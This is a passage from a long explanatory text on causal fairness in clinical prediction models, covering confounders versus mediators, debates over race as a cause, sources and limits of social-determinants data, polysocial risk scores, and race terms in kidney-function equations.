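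To classify a variable, the analyst asks whether a person's group could have changed it. The variable is a confounder if the answer is no and a mediator if the answer is "possibly", because an arrow in a causal diagram means only that an effect is possible. Omitting the arrow is a stronger claim, since it rules the effect out. For example, an analyst who classifies housing as a confounder is claiming that group has no influence on anyone's housing.

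Treating a social condition as a mediator also requires an assumption. Plečko and Bareinboim's basic model allows no hidden common causes between its sets of variables, apart from those that link group to the confounders. If housing is a mediator, any association between group and housing that the recorded confounders do not explain counts as an effect of group. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses the same template and also requires that holding the confounders fixed block every non-causal path between group and outcome. Hospital records are unlikely to meet this requirement because they rarely describe a patient's childhood or family wealth.

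### One gap, two explanations

Suppose first that the grandparents of people in group B came to the region poor, and that families pass on both their group and their homes. Nobody today treats members of group B differently. The diagram is then

`group B ↔ unstable housing → illness`

and all 8 points of the gap are confounded. Now suppose that the two groups started out equally well housed, but landlords prefer tenants from group A:

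`group B → unstable housing → illness`

All 8 points are now an indirect effect of group. The direct effect is zero under both diagrams, because people with the same housing have the same risk whatever their group. But a law that stopped landlords from discriminating would reduce illness in group B only if the second diagram is right.

Housing could also be partly a pathway and partly a confounder. Group B has 400 more people in unstable housing than group A, and every 100 of them add 20 cases of illness, or 2 points of the gap. If discrimination put 300 of the 400 there and family history the other 100, then 6 points of the gap are an indirect effect and 2 are due to confounding. Researchers cannot determine this split from the hospital's records.

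Researchers who treat a pathway as a confounder can reach the wrong conclusion even when their calculations are correct. *Types of predictor variables*, a chapter of an online regression textbook, describes a dispute over deaths from COVID-19. Yehia and colleagues (2020) adjusted for several demographic variables, comparing patients who were similar on them, and concluded that race and ethnicity were not associated with mortality. Katikireddi and colleagues (2021) replied that the adjustment had produced this conclusion. If race affects health partly through socioeconomic status, comparing only people of equal status removes that part of the effect. An analyst could make the same mistake in the two-group example by adjusting for housing, finding no remaining gap and reporting that group does not matter.

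### Where income, neighbourhood and health-care use belong

Time order settles some cases because a cause has to come before its effect. People acquire their racial classification at birth, long before they earn an income. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* (Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues, 2018) quotes Kaufman and Cooper's argument that, in a racially stratified society, everything researchers measure about an adult's social, physical and mental state comes after race. On this view, an adult's income, job and education are all mediators.

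Conditions in childhood are harder to place. A baby's race did not make its parents poor, so the family's income at birth looks like a confounder, and Nuru-Jeter and colleagues accept that it may be one. However, the parents may have been poor because employers and banks discriminated against them. If "group" means the patient's own membership, that earlier discrimination is part of the shared history behind the double-headed arrow. If the question is how much of today's gap racism has caused over several generations, the parents' poverty is on the pathway:

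`past discrimination → parents' poverty → illness`

Answering the second question requires a diagram that includes racism as a separate variable. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues favour measuring racism because researchers can say more clearly what it would mean to change it. The example also shows that a confounded gap may still be the result of serious injustice that happened before the patient was born.

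Illness can also reduce income. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues judge that most of the evidence favours an effect of social position on health over the reverse, but a study that measures both at the same time cannot separate the two effects. Adjusting for income does not adjust for wealth. Among Americans with similar incomes, racial minorities have only a fraction of the net worth of White people, so the racial gap in health that remains after the adjustment will include the effects of wealth.

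Researchers differ on whether neighbourhood is a confounder or a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, and Tang and colleagues likewise say that a person's race is not a plausible cause of environmental conditions. Yet Nuru-Jeter and colleagues list housing and lending among the areas where racial discrimination continues, which would make an adult's address a mediator. The two positions are partly about different variables. One resident's race does not affect a district's air quality, but it may affect whether that person lives there. A model that assigns each patient the air quality at their address combines the two variables, so the analyst has to consider how the patient came to live there. The parents' address at birth is a reasonable confounder for a young child, but the address of a 50-year-old who has moved several times is easier to defend as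 a mediator.

Health-care use also comes after group membership, so time order rules out the confounder box in most cases. The case for calling it a mediator is that people who cannot get appointments go without treatment and become sicker. But people also visit doctors because they are already ill:

`visits ← early illness → later illness`

Unrecorded early illness is then a hidden common cause of visits and later health, which the standard fairness model assumes does not exist. Visits also affect which illnesses are recorded, so part of their apparent effect on health may be an effect on the label. An analyst can reduce the first problem by counting only visits that patients make when well, such as routine check-ups. The same ambiguity arises when builders decide whether a model may learn from visit counts.

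### What a race coefficient can mean

Many health studies fit a regression, an equation that gives each variable a number called a coefficient. The race coefficient is the average difference in a health outcome between racial groups among people who are alike on the other variables. Researchers usually interpret this difference as the effect of race if the other variables are confounders. If they include mediators, it can be interpreted at most as the direct effect, which is the part of the effect that does not pass through those mediators.

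Both readings are easy to over-interpret. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues report that authors quite often attribute a leftover race coefficient to genetic differences, although unmeasured social conditions could equally explain it. Small decisions in the analysis also affect the coefficient. In Braveman and colleagues' study of mothers and babies in California, the size and statistical significance of racial gaps depended on whether the researchers adjusted for income or education, and on how they categorized people.

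VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), as summarised by Nuru-Jeter and colleagues, suggested dividing a racial gap in health into the part that would disappear if adults in both groups had the same socioeconomic position and the part that would remain. This interpretation requires imagining a change to income or housing, which governments and charities do change, rather than to a person's race.

If group B in the two-group example had group A's housing, 200 people in B would have unstable housing and 800 would not, so 80 + 160 = 240 would fall ill. That is 24%, the same as in group A, so the whole gap would disappear. The result is the same whether family history or discrimination put people in unstable housing, but it depends on housing actually affecting health and on the analyst having measured the relevant conditions properly.

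### Can race vary while everything else stays the same?

A causal effect is usually defined as the difference in outcome between two situations that differ in one respect. A drug's effect, for example, is the difference between a patient's health with the drug and that patient's health without it. Some statisticians have long doubted that race fits this definition, because no experimenter can assign it. Others work around the problem by varying what a decision-maker believes about a person's race. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* mentions studies in which researchers show clinicians fictitious patients, assign each patient's race at random and compare the diagnoses or treatments.

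Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this workaround misses the real difficulty. She accepts that researchers can swap names or faces on otherwise identical files, but objects that race is more than those signs. Most scholars profess the view that slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to jobs created racial categories over centuries, and that those categories shape how people interpret everything else about a person. If that view is right, two files that differ only in the name do not describe people who are otherwise the same.

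*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) discusses which variables to adjust for when studying whether prosecutors charge Black suspects more readily than white ones. Researchers typically adjust for the suspect's socioeconomic status so that only race differs. But perceiving someone as Black may already involve assumptions about their status. In that case, adjusting for status removes part of the effect the researchers set out to study. Researchers who adjust anyway may be acting on an unstated moral view that prosecutors are entitled to take status into account.

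The same criticism applies to the arrows inside the standard fairness model. Plečko and Bareinboim discuss admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to be admitted. In one simple model of this gap, men are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments, applicants to those departments are 70 points more likely to be admitted, and sex has no direct effect. The product, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, accounts for the whole gap. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), also by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, argues that such diagrams require a "Sex-On-Its-Own" that would keep its present meaning even if it had no connection with choice of department or career aims. In their view, these patterns are part of what sex is as a social category, so an analyst cannot delete an arrow and leave the category unchanged. An essay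 in *Phenomenal World* (2019) extends the objection to methods that separate fair paths from unfair ones, because those methods still begin by switching race from one value to another at the top of a diagram.

One reply is that causation does not require an intervention. *Causal inference*, an epidemiology article, uses Pearl and colleagues' definition, under which X causes Y if Y's value depends on X. States such as ethnicity, sex or high cholesterol can then be causes even if nobody specifies how they would change. This answers the objection that nobody can assign race, but not Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because an analyst still needs to know what else changes when race does.

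*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a commentary, calls the controversy "something of a storm in a teacup" for epidemiologists. It accepts general statements that race is a cause, but urges care with numerical ones, such as a claim that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease had they been Afro-Caribbean. This distinction is useful to an auditor. Few people doubt that race affects health in the United States in some way, but when software reports that, say, 3 points of a gap are the direct effect of race, the figure depends on what the analyst counted as part of race.

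Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers who test empirically for discrimination to state what they take race to be and what they regard as fair treatment in light of it, but they do not reject such tests. Their objection is also much weaker against VanderWeele and Robinson's interpretation, in which nobody's race changes. A hospital can estimate what better housing would do for group B without settling what group membership consists of, but it cannot tell from that estimate whether anyone discriminated.

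### Auditing social conditions instead of groups

Tang and colleagues go further and argue that audits should measure social conditions themselves instead of starting from attributes such as race and sex. They argue that including these conditions in the diagrams as mediators is not enough, because an effect of race that runs through a neighbourhood is still a comparison between races, not the effect of improving the neighbourhood. They add that a mediator is only a step between race and illness, whereas a government can alter a clinic or a bus route for residents of every race.

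They illustrate such a change with a simulation of breast-cancer screening. Giving women in a deprived region the screening ages of a better-off region raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. Both sets of screening ages came from White women, so the simulation compared regions rather than races.

Tang and colleagues also point out that diagrams of individuals represent communities badly. Most causal methods assume that changing one person's circumstances does not change anyone else's. But if the two groups in the example compete for a fixed number of good homes, moving a family from group B into one keeps another family out. Group B's illness would still fall to the estimated 24%, but more illness in group A would offset part of that drop.

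A quota for minority applicants can also be a flawed remedy. In their model of college admissions, it can leave other applicants from the poor region facing a higher bar than minority applicants from the rich region, unless the gap in preparation between the regions is large enough. The group model in the two-group example has a similar flaw, because it offers places to well-housed people in B and none to badly housed people in A.

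Some evidence supports the view that conditions matter more than group labels. A review by Nuru-Jeter and colleagues describes a study of two adjoining census tracts in Baltimore where Black and White residents lived side by side with similar incomes and rates of high-school graduation. National surveys show racial gaps in health, but in these tracts both groups had the same high rates of illness. The study covered only one disadvantaged area, though, and the two groups might not be equally healthy in better conditions. But other research in the same review found racial gaps at every socioeconomic level, and these gaps may be widest near the top. One study found Black Americans at a disadvantage even among people with incomes of at least $175,000.

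An audit by social conditions alone could miss such gaps. Suppose that poor treatment raises the rate of illness among people in group B with stable housing from 20% to 25%, or 100 people out of 400, while all the other figures stay the same. Across both groups, 260 of the 1,200 people with stable housing now fall ill. A model with housing as its only input gives each of them a score of 21.7%, which matches their overall rate. An audit by housing therefore finds no error, even though the score is too high for those in A and too low for those in B. Tang and colleagues' admissions model would not reveal the problem either, because it deliberately leaves out discrimination within a region.

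The audit by group in the original example failed in the opposite way, by averaging over housing. An auditor with enough data should therefore compare outcomes for each combination of group and condition. Many auditors will have data only on group, because hospitals record race far more often than housing. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues consider comparisons by race alone useful for revealing trends, attracting attention and helping to direct money, but warn that they do not explain a gap and can encourage readers to think it natural. Tang and colleagues' proposal is most convincing as an addition to group comparisons and as a reason to collect the missing data.

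### Working with rival diagrams

Analysts rarely explain how they chose the variables to adjust for. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues reviewed 836 studies that the *American Journal of Epidemiology* published from 2013 to 2016. Of these, 62% adjusted for race or socioeconomic position, and only a third of that 62% gave a reason. A short procedure would make the choice visible:

1. Draw at least two diagrams that informed people would defend. *Relative impact of genetic ancestry and neighborhood socioeconomic status on all-cause mortality*, a study of African Americans, drew one diagram from biomedical theory and another from social science.
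2. For each disputed variable, write down when it was measured, what could have caused it and why it belongs in its box. Give reasons for missing arrows in particular.
3. Work out each conclusion under every diagram, and report which conclusions hold under all of them and which depend on one.

A careful analyst would add a third diagram for the two-group example, alongside the two about family history and discrimination. It would show the possibility that all 800 people with unstable housing lost their homes because of a chronic illness, which also makes them likely to fall ill again, and that housing itself has no effect on health.

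| Conclusion | Family history | Housing discrimination | Earlier illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with unstable housing are at higher risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving group B the same housing as group A would close the gap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ending housing discrimination would narrow the gap | No | Yes | No |

The hospital can use housing to predict illness whichever of the three diagrams is correct. Before it pays for housing, it should check whether patients became ill before or after they lost their homes. Evidence about discrimination has to come from outside the hospital, for example from tests in which matched applicants from each group ask landlords about the same flats.

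## Obtaining social data and testing whether it helps

An auditor can check a model against patients' housing only if someone has recorded where and how they live. Model builders who lack this information can ask patients, use diagnosis codes, extract details from clinical notes or look up census figures for each address. All four methods leave people out, often those in difficult circumstances.

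### Comparing the sources

| Source | Patients covered | Main source of error | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Few, unless the hospital asks everyone | Answers go out of date | People who distrust the hospital or rarely attend |
| Diagnosis codes | Very few | Staff leave out most social problems | Patients with urgent medical problems |
| Clinical notes | Many for smoking, few for education | Silence may mean no problem or no question | People with few visits |
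| Census data | Nearly everyone with an address | Neighbours differ from each other | People with no fixed address |

Questionnaires give the most specific information, and researchers often use patients' own answers to check the other sources. But many providers don't ask about social needs. *A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score for Identifying Increased Social Risk* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which only 16% to 24% of US clinics and hospitals screened for them. In one national network of community health centres, staff had screened 2% of patients. Research volunteers often skip the questions too. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 15% of participants in All of Us, a US health research programme, had completed its survey of social conditions. Participants answered only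 once, so the survey may miss later changes in their circumstances.

Staff enter Z codes for too few patients to fill this gap. A hospital can try to infer social needs from the rest of the coded record, but this works poorly. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026) reviews 17 US studies of patients with low incomes. In one, Gregory and colleagues compared computer predictions of social need with the answers of 1,550 patients in three health systems. Agreement was poor to fair, even for a model with 78 inputs, and worse for non-White and Hispanic patients. A model that Grant and colleagues tested at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California performed about equally well across racial groups, but its accuracy was modest.

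Incomplete records may explain part of the problem. Razzano also describes a study by Juhn and colleagues of children with asthma, in which 41% of poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children. A model that predicted asthma outcomes made more errors for the poorest quarter.

Clinical notes contain details that codes omit, and software can extract them. Huang and colleagues did this for 10,192 people with type 2 diabetes at University of Florida Health. The software found smoking status for 95% of patients, housing for 42% and education for about 20%. Gaps in the notes are hard to interpret. The software classified 69% of patients as having food insecurity and the other 31% as unknown, with no category for people who had enough to eat. The 69% figure is high enough that the software may have misread some notes.

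Newer language models can process longer and messier text, but researchers still have to choose which text to include. *Mining Social Determinants of Health for Heart Failure Patient 30-Day Readmission* (2025) applies a large language model to the discharge notes of 2,065 patients. When a patient's notes were too long, the researchers kept mainly the sections on social history, physical examination and medical history, so the model could miss a remark about housing in another section.

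Notes also reflect what clinicians choose to ask. Razzano reports that notes at one cancer centre mentioned housing and transport more often for non-White patients and those with low-income insurance. Those patients may have had more trouble with both, or clinicians may have been more inclined to ask them.

Census data avoid these gaps because they describe places, but linking them to patients often loses detail. Yang and colleagues say they used only county-level figures to reduce the risk of identifying anyone, although their table lists smaller census tracts for two of their three databases. In the third database, the patients shared 56 distinct sets of values. Huang and colleagues describe averaging neighbourhood measures over a 250-mile buffer around each postal area. If that figure is not a misprint, each average would combine data from most of Florida.

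Government records can provide personal details without a questionnaire. Lo-Ciganic and colleagues, whose study is also in Razzano's review, linked the insurance claims of 237,259 Medicaid patients in Pennsylvania with records from social services and the criminal justice system. The linked data predicted opioid overdoses substantially better than claims alone. But few hospitals have access to such records, and patients may object to a hospital knowing they have been in prison.

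### Why an area average misclassifies people

Suppose the 2,000 patients in the two-group example live in two districts. The hospital knows what share of each district has unstable housing, but not which patients do.

| District | Patients with unstable housing | Patients who fall ill | Score based on district |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 550 of 1,000 | 310 | 31% |
| South | 250 of 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

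With the usual cut-off of 30%, the hospital offers a place to everyone in the north, including 450 people with stable housing, but to none of the 250 people in the south with unstable housing. Classifying everyone in the north as having unstable housing and everyone in the south as having stable housing misclassifies 700 of the 2,000 patients. Assuming that everybody had stable housing would misclassify 800, so the district figures are only slightly better than having no housing data.

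Researchers usually measure this kind of accuracy by the AUROC, also called the C statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who fell ill has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In this example, the AUROC is 0.62 for a model that uses each patient's housing and 0.54 for one that uses only the district. Unstable housing doubles a person's risk, yet even the first model's AUROC is fairly low, so a low AUROC doesn't show that a social condition is unimportant.

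Area data are more accurate when neighbours live in similar circumstances. If all 800 people with unstable housing lived in the north, classifying patients by district would misclassify only 200 of them. Deprivation indices, which some heart-risk calculators use, are also less accurate where neighbours differ, because they give all residents of an area the same score.

### Adding community data to intensive-care records

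Yang and colleagues tested area data on MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They studied 42,665 adults who had been in intensive care and spent at least three days in hospital. They linked each patient's zip code to community data on subjects such as income, education, transport and health care, and trained models to predict death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days and death within a year.

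Models that used only the community data had an average AUROC below 0.60 for every outcome. Adding these data to the clinical records did not improve the AUROC. For readmission, the AUROC was 0.67 with or without the community data when the clinical inputs were coded data such as test results and diagnoses.

Patients of a single Boston hospital might live in places too similar for community data to help. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the readmission test on 13,324 All of Us patients from 49 states, and the AUROC was 0.60 both times. This check is weaker than it appears because the second dataset had only seven community measures, each assigned by the first three digits of the zip code, which cover a large area.

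Some other measures did improve. For deaths in hospital, adding county data to all the clinical data reduced the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 0.11 to 0.03. The share of survivors whom the model wrongly flagged fell from 9% to 4%, but the model also flagged fewer of the patients who died.

The researchers then examined all patients with diabetes and, separately, those who were Black, over 75, female or non-English-speaking. Across these five groups, they made 405 comparisons of models with and without community data, looking at calibration, false alarms and the share of true cases caught. Adding the data significantly improved the result in 19 comparisons and significantly worsened it in 14. At the 5% significance level they used, about 20 of the 405 would appear significant by chance if the data made no difference.

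The results were most favourable for patients over 75, with five improvements and one decline. Results for Black patients were evenly split, with seven improvements and seven declines. Yang and colleagues conclude that community data can make models fairer for some groups, but these counts only weakly support that conclusion.

### Two studies of heart failure

A team at Northwestern Medicine reported a clearer benefit. It trained five models on data from 210,368 patients in a US heart-failure registry to predict a long hospital stay or death in hospital. It then added 15 social measures based on where patients lived, including two deprivation indices. HealthITAnalytics' *Using Social Determinants of Health Data in Machine Learning Reduced Bias* reports that the best of the original models had missed too many high-risk patients who were female, Black or poor, and that the social measures made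 the predictions fairer. The team found that overall performance, already modest, did not fall.

Yuan Luo, the senior author, said the original models did worse for uninsured and Medicaid patients. He argued that a model can learn to correct such errors if given explicit social variables. The choice of outcome may also have helped. A patient may stay in hospital longer because nobody is at home to look after them, so social conditions can affect the length of a stay even when they add little to a forecast of death.

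Segar, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Based Models Incorporating Social Determinants of Health vs Traditional Models*, used the same registry to predict death in hospital. They trained their models on 123,634 patients and tested them on another 82,420. The added data described patients' zip codes and, according to The Hospitalist, included household income, schooling, poverty and unemployment.

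Adding these data improved predictions for Black patients but not for others. Segar and colleagues measured the change by net reclassification improvement, which rises when a new model raises the predicted risk for patients who die and lowers it for patients who survive. It was 0.22 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.30). Their models also outperformed the registry's established risk score by a wide margin, but they used a different learning method as well as different inputs, so this comparison provides little evidence about the value of social data.

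### Polysocial risk scores

A polysocial risk score combines many social conditions into one number. In a simple version, researchers add up points. *Association of polysocial risk score, cardiovascular health status* sorts 314,039 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, by total points and places 10.9% of them in the high-risk group. Huang and colleagues instead trained models to weight the conditions by how well each predicted hospital admission.

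A study of 10,192 Florida patients with diabetes used individual social data from clinical notes and 114 measures of the areas around them, such as crime and access to food. Its models predicted whether a patient would be hospitalized within a year. The AUROC was 0.70 to 0.71 with individual data, 0.60 to 0.62 with area data and 0.72 with both. In a later year's data, 28.1% of patients in the top 5% of scores were hospitalized, compared with 2.2% in the bottom tenth.

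The team checked fairness by comparing miss rates, the share of hospitalised patients whom the model had classed as low risk. In the next table, a ratio above 1 means the model missed Black or Hispanic patients more often than White patients. XGBoost combines many decision trees, while ridge regression is a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs.

| Comparison and method | Individual data | Area data | Both |
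|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White, XGBoost | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| Black and White, ridge regression | 1.18 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Hispanic and White, XGBoost | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.22 |
| Hispanic and White, ridge regression | 1.73 | 2.12 | 1.32 |

Area data alone gave the least equal results in every row. Adding area data to individual data moved the ratio further from equality in two rows, barely changed it in one and moved it closer to equality in one. More social data therefore did not reliably make these models fairer.

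Huang and colleagues then altered the ridge model's inputs to weaken their association with race. This reduced the Black–White ratio from 1.44 to 1.07, while the AUROC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The same method overcorrected for Hispanic patients and left the model biased against White patients. Another correction brought Black and White miss rates closer together but cut the AUROC to 0.55, which is close to chance.

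The team also attributes 33.8% of the increased risk of hospital admission to unmet social needs. This is a causal claim based on a statistical association. An unrecorded severe illness could cause a patient both to lose their job and to be admitted to hospital, which would inflate the figure.

### The 2026 adaptation

Gou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction*, applied the score to 17,857 adults in primary care, without selecting them by disease. These patients, too, attended University of Florida Health, and 4.2% of them were hospitalized within a year. The adapted score used 13 inputs, including age, sex, race, housing, employment and food security, but no area-level data.

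Without retraining, the original model had an AUROC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing, meaning that patients who went to hospital tended to get lower scores than those who did not. After the researchers retrained it on 70% of the new patients, the AUROC rose to 0.671. Among the remaining 30%, 15.1% of patients with the top 1% of scores went to hospital, compared with 0.9% of those in the bottom 10%.

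The score is hard to call a measure of social risk because its inputs were poor. Drug use was unknown for every patient and smoking status for 99%. The insurance field had the same value for 99.9% of patients, and 93% had a flag for financial constraints. The food field contained only "nourished" (96.3%) and "unknown" (3.7%), yet the analysis ranked food insecurity among the strongest predictors. Because the data identified no food-insecure patients, the model could not have learned how they fared. It may have learned something about which patients had incomplete records. Age was the strongest predictor, so part of the score's accuracy has little to do with social conditions.

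Gou and colleagues also report nearly equal miss rates across groups, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.00. They conclude that moderate accuracy and fairness can go together, but their table shows that this model missed about 99% of hospitalised patients in every group. It looks fair because it detects almost none of these patients, like the model in the two-group example that selects nobody.

A version trained on a more balanced sample of patients caught many more cases, but its error rates differed more between groups. It missed 38% of Black patients who went to hospital, 39% of White patients and 54% of Hispanic patients. For practical use, the team chose a cut-off at which the first model would catch 32% of future admissions. The near-equal ratios must come from a different cut-off, because the model would miss 68% of cases at this one, not 99%.

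### Heart failure in Florida

Researchers in Indiana and Florida also added social data to clinical models. In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 6,207 heart-failure patients, again at University of Florida Health. They predicted death or readmission for heart failure within six months, with separate models for two forms of the disease. In heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat, while in the reduced form it pumps out less. The table gives the AUROC for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

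| Inputs | Preserved ejection fraction | Reduced ejection fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 0.586 | 0.637 |
| Clinical and individual social data | 0.581 | 0.649 |
| Clinical, individual and area social data | 0.603 | 0.641 |

The differences are small and inconsistent. Individual data slightly lowered the AUROC in one group and raised it in the other, while area data did the opposite. Yeh and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals for these changes, and they caution that the gains may not be statistically significant. Their area data described whole counties in 2019, and they had no figures on how accurately the software extracted social details from the notes.

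The models' miss rates also differed between groups. Among patients with preserved ejection fraction, the miss rate for Black patients was 0.78 times the rate for White patients. Among those with reduced ejection fraction, the rate for Hispanic patients was 1.22 times the rate for White patients. After the team applied fairness corrections, these ratios were 0.87 and 0.99. The improvements came from the corrections, so they are not evidence that adding social data makes a model fairer.

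### Why the results are mixed

Clinical records already reflect some of the effects of social conditions. A patient without stable housing may have more emergency visits, worse blood pressure and more untreated illness. A model with those inputs already has part of the information that housing data would provide. In Yeh and colleagues' study, counts of emergency, inpatient and outpatient visits were among the strongest predictors. Yang and colleagues add that a critically ill patient's current condition may matter more than the circumstances that led to it.

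The type of social data matters too. Yang and colleagues note that most earlier studies with community data found no gain in accuracy, while studies with individual data generally found one. The Florida diabetes results fit this pattern. But studies with individual data often focus on one condition, such as HIV risk, so the type of data may not explain the whole difference.

Social data can also greatly benefit a small group while barely improving average accuracy, so a model's builder might overlook the benefit. Suppose a model gives every patient a 20% risk score, which is correct for 95% of them, but the other 5% have a real risk of 40%. Social data that corrected the mistake would reduce the average squared error only from 0.166 to 0.164. But if a hospital helped patients who scored above 30%, it would go from helping nobody in the small group to helping all of them.

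Missing diagnoses can also make housing data look useless, as in the earlier example, so a builder should check the label before discarding social data.

Much also remains untested. Razzano rated 15 of the 17 studies in his review as having a high risk of bias, mainly because researchers had not tested their models on outside data. The fall to 0.40 in Florida shows how badly a score can perform on new patients, even within one health system. *Machine Learning Techniques Used for the Identification of Sociodemographic Factors* (González-Infante, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in cancer research. Only 19 of the 328 records it examined met its criteria, and those studies rarely combined clinical and social data.

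A fair test would compare the same model with and without social data on the same patients. The results would include the uncertainty in any difference, and separate figures for groups too small to have much effect on the overall average.

### How often audits consider social conditions

Social data can be useful for auditing models even when they do not improve predictions. Yang and colleagues compared how their readmission models performed for patients from different communities, and found that false alarms were more common for those from areas with low incomes, less schooling or more commuting by public transport. The researchers suggest that poor access to care may explain this, but they did not test it.

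Few researchers carry out such checks. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 90% defined groups by demographic variables such as sex, race and age, and 19% by socioeconomic variables. Insurance appeared in 8%, and income and education in 7% each. The 19% figure overstates the use of social data because the category includes smoking and self-reported health. The search covered only papers that mentioned "bias mitigation", so model builders in general probably check social conditions less often.

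Auditors can also ask patients and staff whom a tool might harm. Mahamadou and colleagues did this for three AI tools at Stanford Health Care, interviewing patients, clinicians and developers. They identified 11 groups at risk. Most were defined by socioeconomic or clinical characteristics, so a standard audit by race and sex would have missed them.

### Objections to collecting social data

Some patients have good reasons to withhold personal information. Yang and colleagues cite efforts to sterilise American Indians and the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. They argue that hospitals need patients' consent and trust before collecting social data. Using census data avoids questioning patients, but detailed area data can help someone identify them. A patient who told a doctor about an eviction may also not have expected software to extract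 it from the notes and use it in a risk score.

Social data can also expose people to stigma. A doctor who sees "homeless" or "drug use" on a screen may take a patient's symptoms less seriously. Hospitals can limit this risk by restricting who sees the details. In the prototype that Gou and colleagues describe, doctors see the risk score, while case managers and social workers can open the information behind it. This protects patients only partly, because a high "social risk" score could still influence a doctor.

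Using social data can also disadvantage patients at higher risk if a hospital ranks patients by how much they are likely to benefit. Suppose a care programme halves the risk of illness for people with stable housing, from 20% to 10%. For people with unstable housing, who often cannot get to the clinic, it reduces the risk by only a fifth, from 40% to 32%. A model with housing data would rank the better-housed patients higher because their risk falls by 10 percentage points instead of 8, although the others are at much higher risk. Social variables in insurers' spending models can also affect who gets resources.

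Leaving housing out of the data would hide this problem without making the programme work better for badly housed patients. With the data, the hospital can see which patients the programme isn't helping and try home visits or transport. It can also rank patients by need instead of expected benefit. But the hospital doesn't have to do any of this just because it has the data, so patients have reason to ask how it will use their answers before they give them.

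Patients may also ask what they will get in return for sharing this information. Only one of the 17 studies in Razzano's review evaluated a programme that responded to the needs it found. That programme gave financial assistance to cancer patients. None of the studies used a randomised trial or a similarly strong design to test whether such a response worked. A hospital that cannot yet offer help could ask a random sample of consenting patients about their circumstances and use the answers only to audit its model, so that fewer people give up their privacy.

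## Using race, a deprivation index or neither as an input

Model developers who can't get data on patients' social conditions may consider using race instead, because hospitals often record it and it is associated with those conditions. They can also use a deprivation index based on the patient's address, or use neither. The choice affects who gets help, and removing race can benefit a disadvantaged group in one model and harm the same group in another.

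### What race adds when social records are incomplete

In the two-group example, a model with group as its only input missed every badly housed person in A. A more realistic model would combine group with other inputs. Suppose staff record unstable housing for all 200 patients in A who have it, but for only 150 of the 600 in B who do.

| Patients | Number | Fall ill | Score without group | Score with group |
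|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unstable housing recorded | 200 | 80 | 40% | 40% |
| B, unstable housing recorded | 150 | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| A, nothing recorded | 800 | 160 | 25.5% | 20% |
| B, nothing recorded | 850 | 260 | 25.5% | 30.6% |

Without group as an input, the hospital selects 350 people at its 30% cut-off, 140 of whom fall ill. Adding group puts the predicted risk of everyone in B above the cut-off, so the hospital selects 1,200 people and reaches 400 of the 560 future cases. The extra places go to 450 people in B with unstable housing that staff failed to record, and to 400 well-housed people whose real risk is 20%. With complete housing records, the hospital could select all 800 high-risk people and no one else.

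In this example, the group term directs more help to the disadvantaged group. For decades, a race term in the standard formula for kidney function directed less help to Black patients.

### The race multiplier for kidney function

Damaged kidneys filter blood slowly, but the filtration rate is hard to measure directly. Laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a low value means poor kidney function.

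Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the race term to an equation published in 1999, which raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%. Its successor, CKD-EPI, raised it by about 16%:

`reported eGFR = estimate from creatinine, age and sex × 1.159 if the patient is Black`

Researchers justified the multiplier by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average, and muscle produces creatinine. On this view, the same creatinine level indicated healthier kidneys in a Black patient than in a non-Black patient.

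The multiplier mattered most near an eGFR of 20, the level at which doctors can generally refer a patient for a transplant. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient both have an estimate of 18 before adjustment for race. The White patient qualifies, but the Black patient's reported value is 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. The Black patient does not qualify until the unadjusted estimate falls to about 17.3.

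*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. Common estimates of kidney function did not match direct measurements well, and patients reached the threshold estimated filtration rate of 20 sooner without the race term.

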